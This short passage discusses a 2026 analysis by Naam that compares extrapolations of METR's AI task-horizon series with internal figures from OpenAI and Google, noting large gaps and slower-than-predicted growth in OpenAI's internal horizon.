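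*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's series with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is not quite fair to METR, because the extrapolations start from scores on another index, not METR's own measurements. A constant gap would matter little for the growth rate. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, so ordinary research work may be on a slower curve than METR's tasks. Four months of data is far too little to estimate that curve's ceiling.
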